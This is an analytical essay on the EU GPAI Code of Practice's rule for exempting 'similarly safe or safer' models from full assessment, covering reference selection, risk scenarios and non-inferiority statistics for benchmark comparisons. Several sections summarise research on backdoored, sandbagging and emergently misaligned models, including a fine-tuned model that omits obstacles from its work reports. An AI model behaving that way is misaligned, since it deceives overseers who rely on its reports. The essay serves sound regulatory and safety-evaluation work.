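It is less clear whether concern about one risk disqualifies a model as a reference for the others. The narrower reading, that only grounds relating to the risk in question count, fits the structure better, because Appendix 2.1 opens by defining a reference "with regard to a systemic risk". The condition does refer to "the systemic risks stemming from the model", in the plural, which could mean that a serious hacking incident also rules the model out as a reference for biological weapons. But the chapter uses that plural phrase throughout as a stock expression. Even on the narrower reading, a problem that affects several risks,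 such as a general way around the safeguards, would count for all of them.

### Whether a similarly safe or safer model can become a reference

Suppose a developer gives model A the full assessment, including external evaluation. It then releases model B without external evaluation because B is similarly safe to A. Later it wants to release model C, whose closest match is B. Appendix 2.1 does not say whether B can be the reference. The answer depends on whether B counts as having "completed" the full assessment.

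The argument that B has completed the full assessment starts from Measure 1.2, which requires that assessment before any model goes on the market and makes no exception for similarly safe or safer models. If B is lawfully on the market, it must have completed the assessment in the form that applied to it. Appendix 3.5 also waives external evaluation where a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, and it would be odd to say that such a developer never finished its assessment. The drafters could have excluded models like B in a few words if they had wanted to.

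The argument against rests on a passage in Appendix 2.2, under which a developer may have to complete all "previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full systemic risk assessment" if a reference model loses its standing. On this reading, the external evaluation that B skipped is part of the full assessment, so the process is still incomplete for B.

The text favours the second view, though not decisively, because the passage in Appendix 2.2 deals specifically with similarly safe or safer models, while Measure 1.2 states a general duty that other provisions qualify. The rule's purpose also supports this view. If B could serve as the reference for C, and C for D, each model could be slightly riskier than the one before, and no outsider would have evaluated any model after A.

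On this view, B's use of the exemption disqualifies it, rather than its similarity to A. B can still be a reference if the developer has it externally evaluated anyway. It can also be a reference for any risk on which the developer did not claim the status for it, so if the developer skipped external evaluation of B for CBRN but not for cyber offence, B remains available for cyber comparisons. The developer can also compare C directly with A if A is still suitable.

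### Choosing among several references

A large developer may have a dozen eligible models, and the Code does not require it to choose the newest, the most similar or the least capable. Because the status applies to each risk separately, the developer can also use different references for different risks, such as one model for CBRN and another for cyber offence.

For any single risk, however, the developer should use one reference throughout. Appendix 2.2 refers to "the safe reference model" and requires all the candidate's scores to be no higher than that model's, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The made-up scores below show why this matters.

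| Model | General benchmark | Hacking benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reference X | 70 | 40 |
| Reference Y | 80 | 30 |
| Candidate | 78 | 38 |

The candidate scores clearly above X on the general benchmark and above Y on the hacking benchmark, so it fails the comparison with each. It would pass if the developer could compare it with Y on general capabilities and with X on hacking, even though neither reference model has both the candidate's general ability and its hacking skill.

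When a developer uses separate references for separate risks, the candidate can also be unlike any earlier model, for example if it matches model X in biology and model Y in hacking. The developer must still judge whether the overall risk is acceptable under Measure 4.1. In making that judgment, it should consider how the two abilities might be used together.

A developer that wants its candidate to qualify has reason to choose the most capable reference it can, since the candidate's capabilities are then less likely to exceed the reference's. But a more capable reference is likely to have needed stronger safeguards, and a candidate without comparable safeguards may fail the comparison.

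Choosing the reference by score also lets the developer benefit from chance, because benchmark results vary from run to run and the highest of several scores is likely to be partly luck. If the developer runs the same test on five equally capable models, the best score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above their true level, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed. With a standard deviation of two points, the developer gains more than two points of room just by picking the top scorer. It can avoid most of this by choosing the reference before it sees the scores or by testing the chosen model again, but the Code requires neither. The developer must justify its reference in the Model Report but need not mention the models it considered and rejected.

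## Showing that the new model creates no different risks

Once a developer has a reference model, it must show that the candidate is no riskier. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. One compares benchmark scores, and the other two depend on what the developer foresees and knows. These two matter most for dangers that quick tests do not measure, such as a model's dishonesty about its own work or the damage it could do with a new tool.

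### Different risk scenarios

Point (1) of Appendix 2.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires that the developer not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the candidate. The developer can conclude this only after identifying the candidate's risks, taking into account incidents and near misses involving similar models. The glossary counts safe reference models as similar, so the developer must consider any near miss with the reference model.

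A new scenario is enough to fail the condition, even if it is no worse than the old ones. For example, the reference model might answer questions about malware in a chat window, while the candidate can also run code by itself for hours. A criminal who gets advice from the reference model still has to carry out the attack, but the candidate can carry it out after one instruction. The developer should fail the candidate on point (1) even if it thinks the automated attack is no more likely to succeed. If the candidate only gives better advice, the scenario is unchanged but more probable, and the increase falls under point (3).

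Whether a developer notices a difference in risk depends largely on how detailed its scenarios are. Measure 2.2 requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. One example in the METR template is a malicious actor with basic biology knowledge who develops a dangerous pathogen with step-by-step guidance from the model. That description fits both a model that answers typed questions and one that watches the laboratory bench through a camera and corrects the user's mistakes, so a developer with only this scenario would see no difference between them. The developer would see a difference if the scenario also listed which steps the actor cannot manage alone and how the model helps with each. Developers write their own scenarios and benefit from vague ones, so the AI Office has good reason to check the level of detail before it accepts a claim under point (1).

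The safety margin in Appendix 2.2 does not apply to point (1). The chapter's seventh recital partly makes up for this, because Signatories accept the precautionary principle there and agree to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. If customers are already connecting chat models to their company systems, a developer should write a scenario for that use even if it sells the candidate without the connection.

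### Known differences between the models

Point (3) covers changes that make an existing scenario more likely or more harmful. There must be no "known differences" in the models' characteristics that could reasonably be foreseen to increase the risk materially. The relevant characteristics are those listed in Appendix 2.1, from architecture to safety mitigations. There must also be no "other reasonable grounds" to believe that the risk is materially higher.

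The web edition in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* omits architecture and affordances from the list. A developer relying on it still could not ignore new tools, because that edition also keeps the clause on other reasonable grounds, and a powerful new tool can be such a ground.

"Known" applies to the difference between the models, and "reasonably foreseen" applies to the effect of that difference. If a developer is unaware that its candidate model lies more often than the reference model, that difference is not known. But a developer that knows it changed the training data cannot excuse itself by saying it never considered the consequences, if a competent developer would have. What a competent developer would foresee depends partly on published research. As researchers document more side effects of fine-tuning or compression, developers can less easily call those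 effects unforeseeable.

The Code does not specify whose knowledge counts within a company. A tester may notice that the candidate hides its mistakes, but the people who write the Model Report may never hear about it. Measure 8.3 requires Signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and its examples include internal reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. It would be odd if a company could qualify for reduced assessment because those channels had failed.

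"Material" has no definition either. Since the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, the word should refer to those, not to the size of the technical change. But an increase in risk can be measured in relative or absolute terms. If the yearly probability of a €10 billion disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, it rises by 50% in relative terms but only 0.05 percentage points in absolute terms, which adds €5 million a year to the expected damage. A developer that rates risks in single words might call both models "moderate" and record no increase. For catastrophic risks, it is more cautious to report both the relative and the absolute increase and explain why the change is or is not material.

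The clause on other reasonable grounds covers evidence that does not come from a known difference between the models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. If such evidence concerns only the candidate, it counts against the candidate under point (3). If it applies equally to the reference model, the comparison may still hold, but the developer must then ask whether the reference model is still acceptably safe under Appendix 2.1.

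### Whether the test rewards not looking

A condition that depends on known differences seems to favour developers that don't look for them. This concern is greatest for propensities, because a developer can look up a model's architecture, tools and safeguards in its own records but usually has to test the model to learn how often it deceives people or resists instructions.

Other duties limit this incentive. Measure 3.2, which still applies to the candidate, requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, capability limits and emergent properties. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe how the model's propensities differ from those of the developer's other models on the market, which is hard to do without measuring them. The safety margin also applies to point (3), so a developer with little information should need a wider margin and may fail to qualify as a result. Deliberately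 avoiding a relevant test would also be hard to reconcile with the ninth recital's rule on interpreting the Code by its purpose.

These duties make wilful ignorance a breach of the Code, but they do less to prevent superficial testing. Measure 3.2 does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough, or require the developer to repeat the tests on the reference model. A developer that skips this step may find a strange behaviour in the candidate and not know whether it is new. Outsiders may also struggle to distinguish a careless search from a careful one that found nothing.

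METR words its template slightly more strictly. Its hypothetical developer must "identify no" relevant differences, including in deployment, and must continue to monitor for unexpected capabilities and behaviours after granting the status. The word "identify" suggests that the developer has looked for differences. It could document that search by listing every change since the reference model, the risk each change might affect, and the test or argument that ruled out a material increase.

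### A smaller model distilled from the reference

Under the Commission's guidelines, distilling, compressing or fine-tuning the reference model may produce only a new version of it rather than a new model, and it is unclear whether two versions of one model can be compared. Where the comparison is allowed, a distilled model is often the best candidate because it is usually less capable than the model that produced its training data, and most of its risk scenarios will be familiar.

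The developer should still check whether the small model has kept the larger model's safeguards. If the developer trained it mainly on the larger model's successful answers to coding and mathematics questions, the training data contained few examples of refusals. The small model may therefore be more likely to comply with a request for help with an attack, even though it may be less capable of helping. The developer chose the training data, so it knows about this difference and can reasonably foresee the effect.

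A cheaper model can also make repeated attempts affordable, and the Code lists scalability as a source of systemic risk. Suppose the reference model succeeds at a hacking task 10% of the time and the distilled model 5% of the time, at a tenth of the cost. If the attempts are independent, a budget that pays for ten attempts with the reference model gives a 65% chance of at least one success. The same budget pays for 100 attempts with the distilled model, which gives a 99% chance. The distilled model is then more dangerous to any target that does not notice or block the failed attempts.

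Distillation can also pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the teacher had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. Its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

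The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it is less worrying for a small model trained from scratch than for a copy of a model trained on outputs from a modified copy of the same model. In the second case, inspecting the training data is not enough to show that the candidate's propensities are unchanged. The developer should also test the trained model and know where its teacher came from.

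### A compressed version of the reference

Compressing a model by quantisation can leave its training, tools and intended uses unchanged, and often barely changes its ordinary test scores. A compressed model will therefore usually meet point (1). An important exception is a model that becomes small enough to run on an ordinary computer and that the developer lets people download. Users can then run it outside the developer's monitoring, which makes new scenarios possible.

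Point (3) requires more care, because rounding the parameters can change the model's behaviour. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab, Vero and colleagues trained models to behave normally at full precision and badly after compression into GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. They tested this on three models and nine types of compression. In the most effective attack, the rate of insecure code was 88.7 percentage points higher in the compressed models than in the originals.

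The researchers had planted the flaw, so their result does not show that ordinary compression makes models unsafe. It does show that a model can behave well at full precision and badly after compression. The risk is more serious for a developer that compresses another company's open-weight model, because someone may have tampered with it. In either case, the developer can easily run its refusal and honesty tests on the compressed model that it intends to sell.

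### A further fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning is harder to judge because training intended to make a narrow change can alter the model's behavior broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

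Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter, as well as the code. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was there. A developer that did not know the phrase could have tested the model at length and found nothing wrong.

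Most developers would try to exclude the unusually bad training data used in these experiments, but harmless data can also weaken safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on a common set of ordinary instructions. The model's rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose from below 1% to about 16%. Standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or coding do not measure this, so a model could match its reference model on all of them and still be much more likely to help an attacker.

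Given these results, a developer can hardly call a loss of safeguards through fine-tuning unforeseeable. A fine-tuned model can still meet point (3). For example, a model trained to write better French marketing copy may well qualify as similarly safe or safer with respect to CBRN risk if its refusals have held up. The developer should base that conclusion on new tests of refusals and of broader behaviour, because the tests it ran before fine-tuning are no longer good evidence for either.

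Overall safety results can also hide changes. Suppose a fine-tuned candidate scores about the same as its reference model on most alignment tests and takes fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. If in two tests it more often fails to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file, an average would largely hide that decline.

A developer claiming similarity would have to treat the decline as a known difference in propensity and decide whether it was material for each risk. The decline has little bearing on chemical weapons but matters more for loss of control, because people who supervise an AI agent often rely on the agent's reports about its work. If adding instructions to the model's prompt reduced the omissions, the developer could count the instructions as a mitigation for the version that includes them, but not for a version that customers use without them.

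### The same weights with more tools or computing power

A developer can make a model more dangerous without changing any of its parameters. Web access, a command line or permission to run for longer may let the model finish tasks it could previously only describe. The chapter's second recital refers to other software and to the computing resources available when the model runs. Measure 7.6 lists an increase in inference compute, the computing power used to produce an answer, among the changes that can be material.

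A candidate model with access to a command line will often fail both conditions for cyber offence if the reference model had only a chat window. The command line makes automated attacks possible, which is a different scenario, and it is also a known difference in affordances. Smaller changes can pass. For example, a calculator adds little to the risk of harmful manipulation, though a tool that sends personalised messages to thousands of people might add a lot.

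Extra computing power is harder to assess because it does not usually create a new scenario. A model given ten times as long to think may find vulnerabilities it would otherwise have missed, but the attack looks the same. The developer therefore has to rely on point (3), and it should compare the models at the computing limits customers will have. Testing both with the same small amount of computing power would reveal very little, since the results of models with identical weights will differ only by chance.

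A model's behaviour also depends on where it is used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have Claude run a small vending business. With better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

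The losses were trivial, and the two offices are not a controlled comparison. But the case supports the paper's argument that the AI Act assumes risk profiles will stay fairly stable after release, which is often untrue of agents. A developer that moves the same model from supervised office tasks to a setting where strangers try to manipulate it should reassess its scenarios, even if the tools are the same.

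### The same weights with fewer safeguards

A developer that removes a safeguard knows it has made a difference, and can nearly always foresee an increase in the risk that the safeguard addressed. Anthropic's latest models are a useful test of this because they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and pass a verification programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the more permissive safeguards of Mythos as the only difference.

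Nothing shows that Anthropic used the similarly safe or safer rule for either of them. It would have had little need to, because a full assessment already covers a model's different versions. For the previous release, Anthropic assessed overall risk by testing Mythos 5.1, the more permissive configuration. Testing that configuration first is sensible because the developer can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

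If a developer did compare two such versions, with Fable as the reference and Mythos as the candidate, Mythos's looser safeguards would be a strong reason to reject the claim for cyber offence and CBRN risk. The developer could reply that it had replaced filters with vetting, which also counts as a safety mitigation under the Code. It would then need evidence that vetting works about as well, including against stolen accounts and dishonest employees of approved organisations. The claim would be easier to support for harmful manipulation if the safeguards for that risk were the same.

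If Mythos were the reference model and Fable the candidate, Fable's stronger safeguards would support the claim that it creates no different risks. But Fable has many more potential users, and the Code treats the number of users as a source of risk. The two models also share the same weights, so anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have their full capability. The developer would have to show that the safeguards outweigh the wider access, which requires testing them with attacks as well as confirming that they are switched on.

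Test scores can mislead here because safeguards can lower a model's score without making the model less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though the two models had identical weights. The score was lower because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

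The safeguards may also redirect a query to another model, called a fallback model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some queries sent to Fable 5, and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the later Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A developer comparing versions like these should therefore test the underlying model without safeguards, the safeguards themselves and any fallback model.

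## Comparing benchmark scores

The remaining condition, point (2) of Appendix 2.2, compares the two models' scores on quick benchmark tests. The European Commission chapter does not specify which tests to use, how many questions they need or how small a difference must be to count as negligible, and these choices can decide the result.

### The wording of point (2)

The benchmarks must be "relevant" and measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the systemic risk. For cyber offence, for example, a developer needs tests of both general ability and hacking skill. Propensities fall under point (3), not point (2).

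The benchmarks must also be "at least state-of-the-art" and "light-weight". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, beyond best practice, but does not define "light-weight". The two requirements are hard to combine because many of the best tests of dangerous capabilities are long tasks that a model works through with tools. The example tests for loss of control in the METR template include replicating AI research and doing machine-learning engineering. A multiple-choice biology test is much quicker but measures only what the model knows.

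Developers must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which applies the standards in Appendix 3. They cannot rely on the lighter checks that Measure 1.2 requires during development unless those checks met the same standards. Even a light-weight benchmark therefore needs an adequate sample and serious elicitation. The glossary's examples of how to show that a result is accurate include measuring statistical significance and power. A reference model released before July 2025 is unlikely to have scores that meet these standards, so the developer will probably have to test it again.

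The candidate's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but must allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Neither the Code nor METR's template gives a number for any of these.

### What 400 questions can show

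Suppose the reference model answers 70% of 400 questions correctly and the candidate answers 71%. Each score is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind, and another 400 questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score *p* on *n* questions, each either right or wrong, it is:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

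This gives about 2.3 percentage points for each model. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is:

SE(difference) = √( SE(candidate)² + SE(reference)² )

The standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, more than three times the observed difference. The developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed difference to get a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 6 points on the true gain. The candidate may be slightly weaker than the reference, but the scores are also consistent with a true gain of 6 points.

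*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formulas for language models, treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The developer should count the uncertainty from the choice of questions as well as the variation between runs, even though the benchmark is a fixed list on which the candidate scored exactly 71%. Point (2) is about benchmarks that "measure" capabilities, and the danger lies in what the model could do with other problems of the same kind.

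### The margin of error and the safety margin

A developer could read "within a negligible margin of error" leniently, so that the candidate counts as equal unless it scores higher by more than chance would explain. With 400 questions and a reference score of 70%, a candidate could score about 75% and still qualify.

The safety margin has the opposite effect. A less precise test needs a wider margin, so the candidate has to score lower. To be 95% confident that the candidate was no better at all, a developer would need it to score about 65% or less. The cut-off on the same test could therefore be from 65% to 75%, depending on which phrase the developer emphasises.

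The lenient reading is weaker because the Code allows only a "negligible" margin of error, and an error of several points on a 400-question test is hard to call negligible. The safety margin also applies to the whole of point (2), so a developer cannot use measurement error to excuse a higher score and then ignore it when setting the margin. But the 65% cut-off is too strict, because it leaves no room for the minor increases the Code allows.

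A developer can reconcile these phrases by separating the size of a real gain from the uncertainty in measuring it. It first decides how large a real gain must be to count as material, then requires enough evidence that the true gain is smaller. The safety margin then includes an allowance for statistical uncertainty, but it must also cover problems that a standard error does not, such as test questions that leaked into the reference model's training data.

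### Non-inferiority testing

A significance test that finds no significant difference between two models' scores does not show that the models are equal. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a test that is too small would also be likely to give this result. If the candidate's true score were 75% and the reference model's were 70%, a standard test at the 5% level with 400 questions per model would miss the difference about 65% of the time. With 100 questions per model, it would miss the difference almost 90% of the time. A developer that relied on this method would therefore find it easier to qualify for reduced assessment by using fewer questions.

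A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. In medicine, researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Here the concern is that the candidate might be too capable, so the direction is reversed:

1. Before seeing any scores, the developer fixes a limit, the largest gain it would accept as immaterial.
2. It tests both models and calculates the upper bound on the candidate's true gain.
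3. The candidate passes only if the upper bound is below the limit.

With a limit of 2 points, the candidate in the example fails because the upper bound is about 6. This means that 400 questions are too few to support the claim, not that the candidate is more capable.

The developer can work out in advance how many questions it needs to put to each model:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [ *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) ] / (*m* − *d*)²

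In this formula, *p* and *q* are the true scores of the two models, *m* is the limit and *d* is the candidate's true lead, which is negative if the candidate is weaker. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645 if the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a candidate whose true lead equals the limit. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that a candidate with the assumed true score would pass 80% of the time.

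For two equal models at 70% and a limit of 2 points, the result is 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 questions for each model. With only 400 questions, an equal candidate would pass about 15% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods, allows only a 2.5% chance of a false pass, which would raise the requirement to about 8,200 questions.

The developer needs fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones and compares their answers question by question. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. The number needed then depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. Two models that each score 70% would disagree like this on 42% of questions if their errors were independent, but a model and its close relative might disagree on only 20%. The table shows how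 many questions the developer needs in each case, with the same 2-point limit and 80% power.

| Candidate's true score, with the reference at 70% | Questions per model, independent results | Questions per model, same questions and 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 25,700 | 12,400 |
| 70% | 6,500 | 3,100 |
| 68% | 1,650 | 770 |
| 65% | 550 | 250 |
| 60% | 190 | 80 |

The rule is most useful when a developer releases a model much smaller and weaker than its flagship. If the smaller model scores 10 points lower, a short test can show the difference. Developers need thousands of questions only when the two models are nearly equal, and a light-weight benchmark may then be too small to support the claim that the new model is similarly safe or safer.

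*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, also finds that the number of questions needed depends on how much the models disagree, not on how difficult the test is. It notes that halving the limit quadruples that number. A large enough sample makes the test informative but doesn't guarantee that the candidate will pass.

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and these provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. In Miller's results for Anthropic models on one reading test, correcting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A developer would need about nine times as many questions to offset this roughly threefold increase. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for comparing a candidate with a reference model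 on grouped data.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, which adds error to its score. The developer can reduce this error by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition helps much less, because it adds no new questions.

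### Why every score has to pass

Point (2) is much stricter than it looks because it applies to all the benchmarks. If two models are equally capable, each has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the candidate scores no higher on any of them is about 1 in 1,000. A developer with an equally capable candidate will therefore nearly always have to rely on the margin of error or the allowance for minor increases.

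A non-inferiority test helps, but the developer must plan for the number of benchmarks. If an equally capable candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% requires about a 98% chance on each test, which takes about 14,000 questions per benchmark for each model under the same assumptions as before. In practice the benchmarks may overlap, which makes the problem less severe.

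Requiring every score to pass prevents losses in some skills from offsetting a dangerous gain in another, as could happen with an average if a model became better at finding software vulnerabilities and worse at history. It also controls the risk of a false claim, because a candidate whose true gain reaches the limit on even one benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

The drawback is that a developer is more likely to qualify if it uses fewer benchmarks, which puts careful developers that test many skills at a disadvantage. An equally capable candidate has a 1 in 8 chance of scoring no higher on any of three benchmarks, over 100 times its chance with ten. One remedy is to combine short tests of the same skill into a larger benchmark before seeing any results. Each benchmark then has more questions, and the candidate has fewer chances to fail by accident, so long as the developer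 does not mix hacking tests with general knowledge tests.

### Setting the limit

A developer needs a reason for its limit on how large a gain counts as immaterial, because the statistics do not determine that limit. A limit of 2 points is only an illustration. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing the limit on something substantive, such as a service requirement or known measurement noise, instead of picking a round number.

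*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows how easily a limit can be chosen too late. The study compared compressed versions of coding models using a limit of 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. They had a substantive reason, since the smallest improvement they found when moving from a model with 3 billion parameters to one with 7 billion was 5.2 points. They also disclosed that their verdicts would be the same for any limit from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a narrow range. A developer with a product to release could also choose its limit after seeing the results, and not mention it.

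For systemic risks, the limit should depend on how much extra harm a higher score implies, but the METR template notes that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. The limit could instead be based on the developer's own risk tiers, which have to be measurable. If the next cyber tier starts at 80% on a hacking test and the reference model scores 70%, a 2-point limit would let the candidate cover a fifth of the distance to that tier. That might be acceptable once, but less so if the developer allowed the same gain with every release. Even a 1-point gain could be too much if the reference model is already close to the next tier.

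### Who chooses the benchmarks

The developer chooses which benchmarks to use. *Under the radar* (2024), from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that policy proposals at the time would let companies select which evaluations to run. The Code limits this freedom by requiring that benchmarks be relevant and state of the art. Developers must also record why they chose a state-of-the-art method and give that record to the AI Office on request. But the Code has no list of approved benchmarks, so two developers could make the same claim using entirely different tests.

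A developer has a lot of room to choose which benchmark results to report. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks on two equally capable models. On average, the candidate will score lower on ten of them by chance, and the developer could report only those ten. This would breach the duty to put all relevant evaluation results in the Model Report, but the breach would be hard to detect if the developer argued that the other ten were not relevant. The developer could avoid suspicion of selective reporting by naming its benchmarks before testing the candidate.

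Popular benchmarks are also a poor source of tests for specific risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to map 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities that matter under EU rules. They argue that these benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risks. Common tests of reasoning or knowledge may be good enough for the general half of point (2), but the developer will usually need specialised tests for the risk-specific half. These tend to be newer and may have fewer questions.

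A small specialised test gives a very imprecise result. If both models solve 20 of 40 hacking tasks, the upper bound on the candidate's true gain is about 18 points, assuming independent results. Comparing the models task by task could lower that bound, but probably not to 2 points. The developer would then have to find more tasks, show that the candidate is much weaker, or accept that the benchmark does not support the claim.

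### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions, a perfect model will score about 95%. A reference model at 94% and a much more capable candidate at 95% would then look almost the same.

Saturation also makes the comparison look more reliable than it is. Scores vary less near 100%, so two models at 95% need only about 1,500 questions each to pass with a 2-point limit, compared with 6,500 at 70%. A developer that picks an easy test can therefore support its claim with fewer questions and stronger-looking statistics, although the test reveals less about the models. The same problem arises when a test is so hard that both models score close to zero.

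A fixed limit can also mean different things at different score levels. A rise from 96% to 98% is only 2 points, but it halves the error rate. If an attack required 20 independent steps and a model succeeded at each step at these rates, its chance of completing the attack would rise from 44% to 67%. Near the top of the scale, the developer should compare error rates as well as scores.

The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out saturated tests, which no longer distinguish between models. But whether a test is saturated depends on the models being compared. A test that is useless for comparing the leading models of late 2026 may still work well for comparing a small candidate model with a reference model from mid-2025. The developer should check that both scores fall well inside the range where the test can distinguish between models.

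### Current guidance on the statistics

There is official guidance on running these tests, though none of it sets a limit for Appendix 2.2. The most relevant is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members include the EU, the UK and the US. Its document is for outside evaluators, but most of its advice applies equally to a developer testing its own models. It recommends that evaluators:

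- check for saturation and use power analysis to decide how many questions they need;
- score every model's answers in the same way and report the uncertainty in the results;
- record the plan for the tests before running them;
- keep the questions they use to tune prompts and settings separate from those they use for the final score.

The last recommendation makes comparisons on small benchmarks less precise. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 400-question benchmark, this leaves about 100 for the comparison. If the candidate then scored 1 point higher than a reference model that scored 70%, its true gain could be almost 12 points, compared with 6 if all 400 questions were used. A developer could instead tune on other questions and keep the whole benchmark for the comparison.

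The document also addresses whether both models should be tested with the same prompts and settings. Evaluators measuring a model's capabilities may have to adapt these to each model, because a prompt that suits one may make another look weak. For point (2), the developer should put as much effort into eliciting the candidate's capabilities as the reference's. Otherwise, a low candidate score may reflect weak elicitation or a model that recognised the test and held back. The network leaves open whether versions of evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice, although the rule depends on light-weight tests.

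The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on the same problems. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for language models. Another NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, says that common ways of analysing benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misjudge uncertainty. In the full report that it summarises, NIST analysed 22 models on three popular benchmarks using statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty. This method measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler ones, and could help a developer that has only a few hundred good questions.

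The network's document does not cover how to interpret results. A developer that follows it can accurately report that its candidate's true gain is probably below 3 points, but must still decide whether 3 points is immaterial. The AI Office could help by publishing a default limit, or at least by requiring developers to state theirs in advance.

### The Joint Research Centre's review of safety benchmarks

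*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reviews benchmarks for the four specified risks and considers how they could help decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the review. It was written by an outside expert and does not represent the Commission's position. It draws on the third draft of the Code and does not discuss Appendix 2, but its findings show that the supply of tests is uneven.

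Benchmarks are most developed for cyber offence, where they cover offensive skills, spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and autonomous operations. Several groups are working on tests for biological and chemical weapons. Tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test has an AI try to persuade another AI to hand over money, a very different task from influencing an election. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled human. This measure is informative about autonomy but is not light-weight.

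Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets and notes that many safety benchmarks cover only narrow topics and that many rely on questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Fixed benchmarks also become obsolete as models improve, so Vanschoren suggests that the authorities review them every six months. A developer claiming similarity for manipulation or loss of control therefore has much less benchmark evidence to draw on than one claiming it for cyber offence, and should use a wider safety margin.

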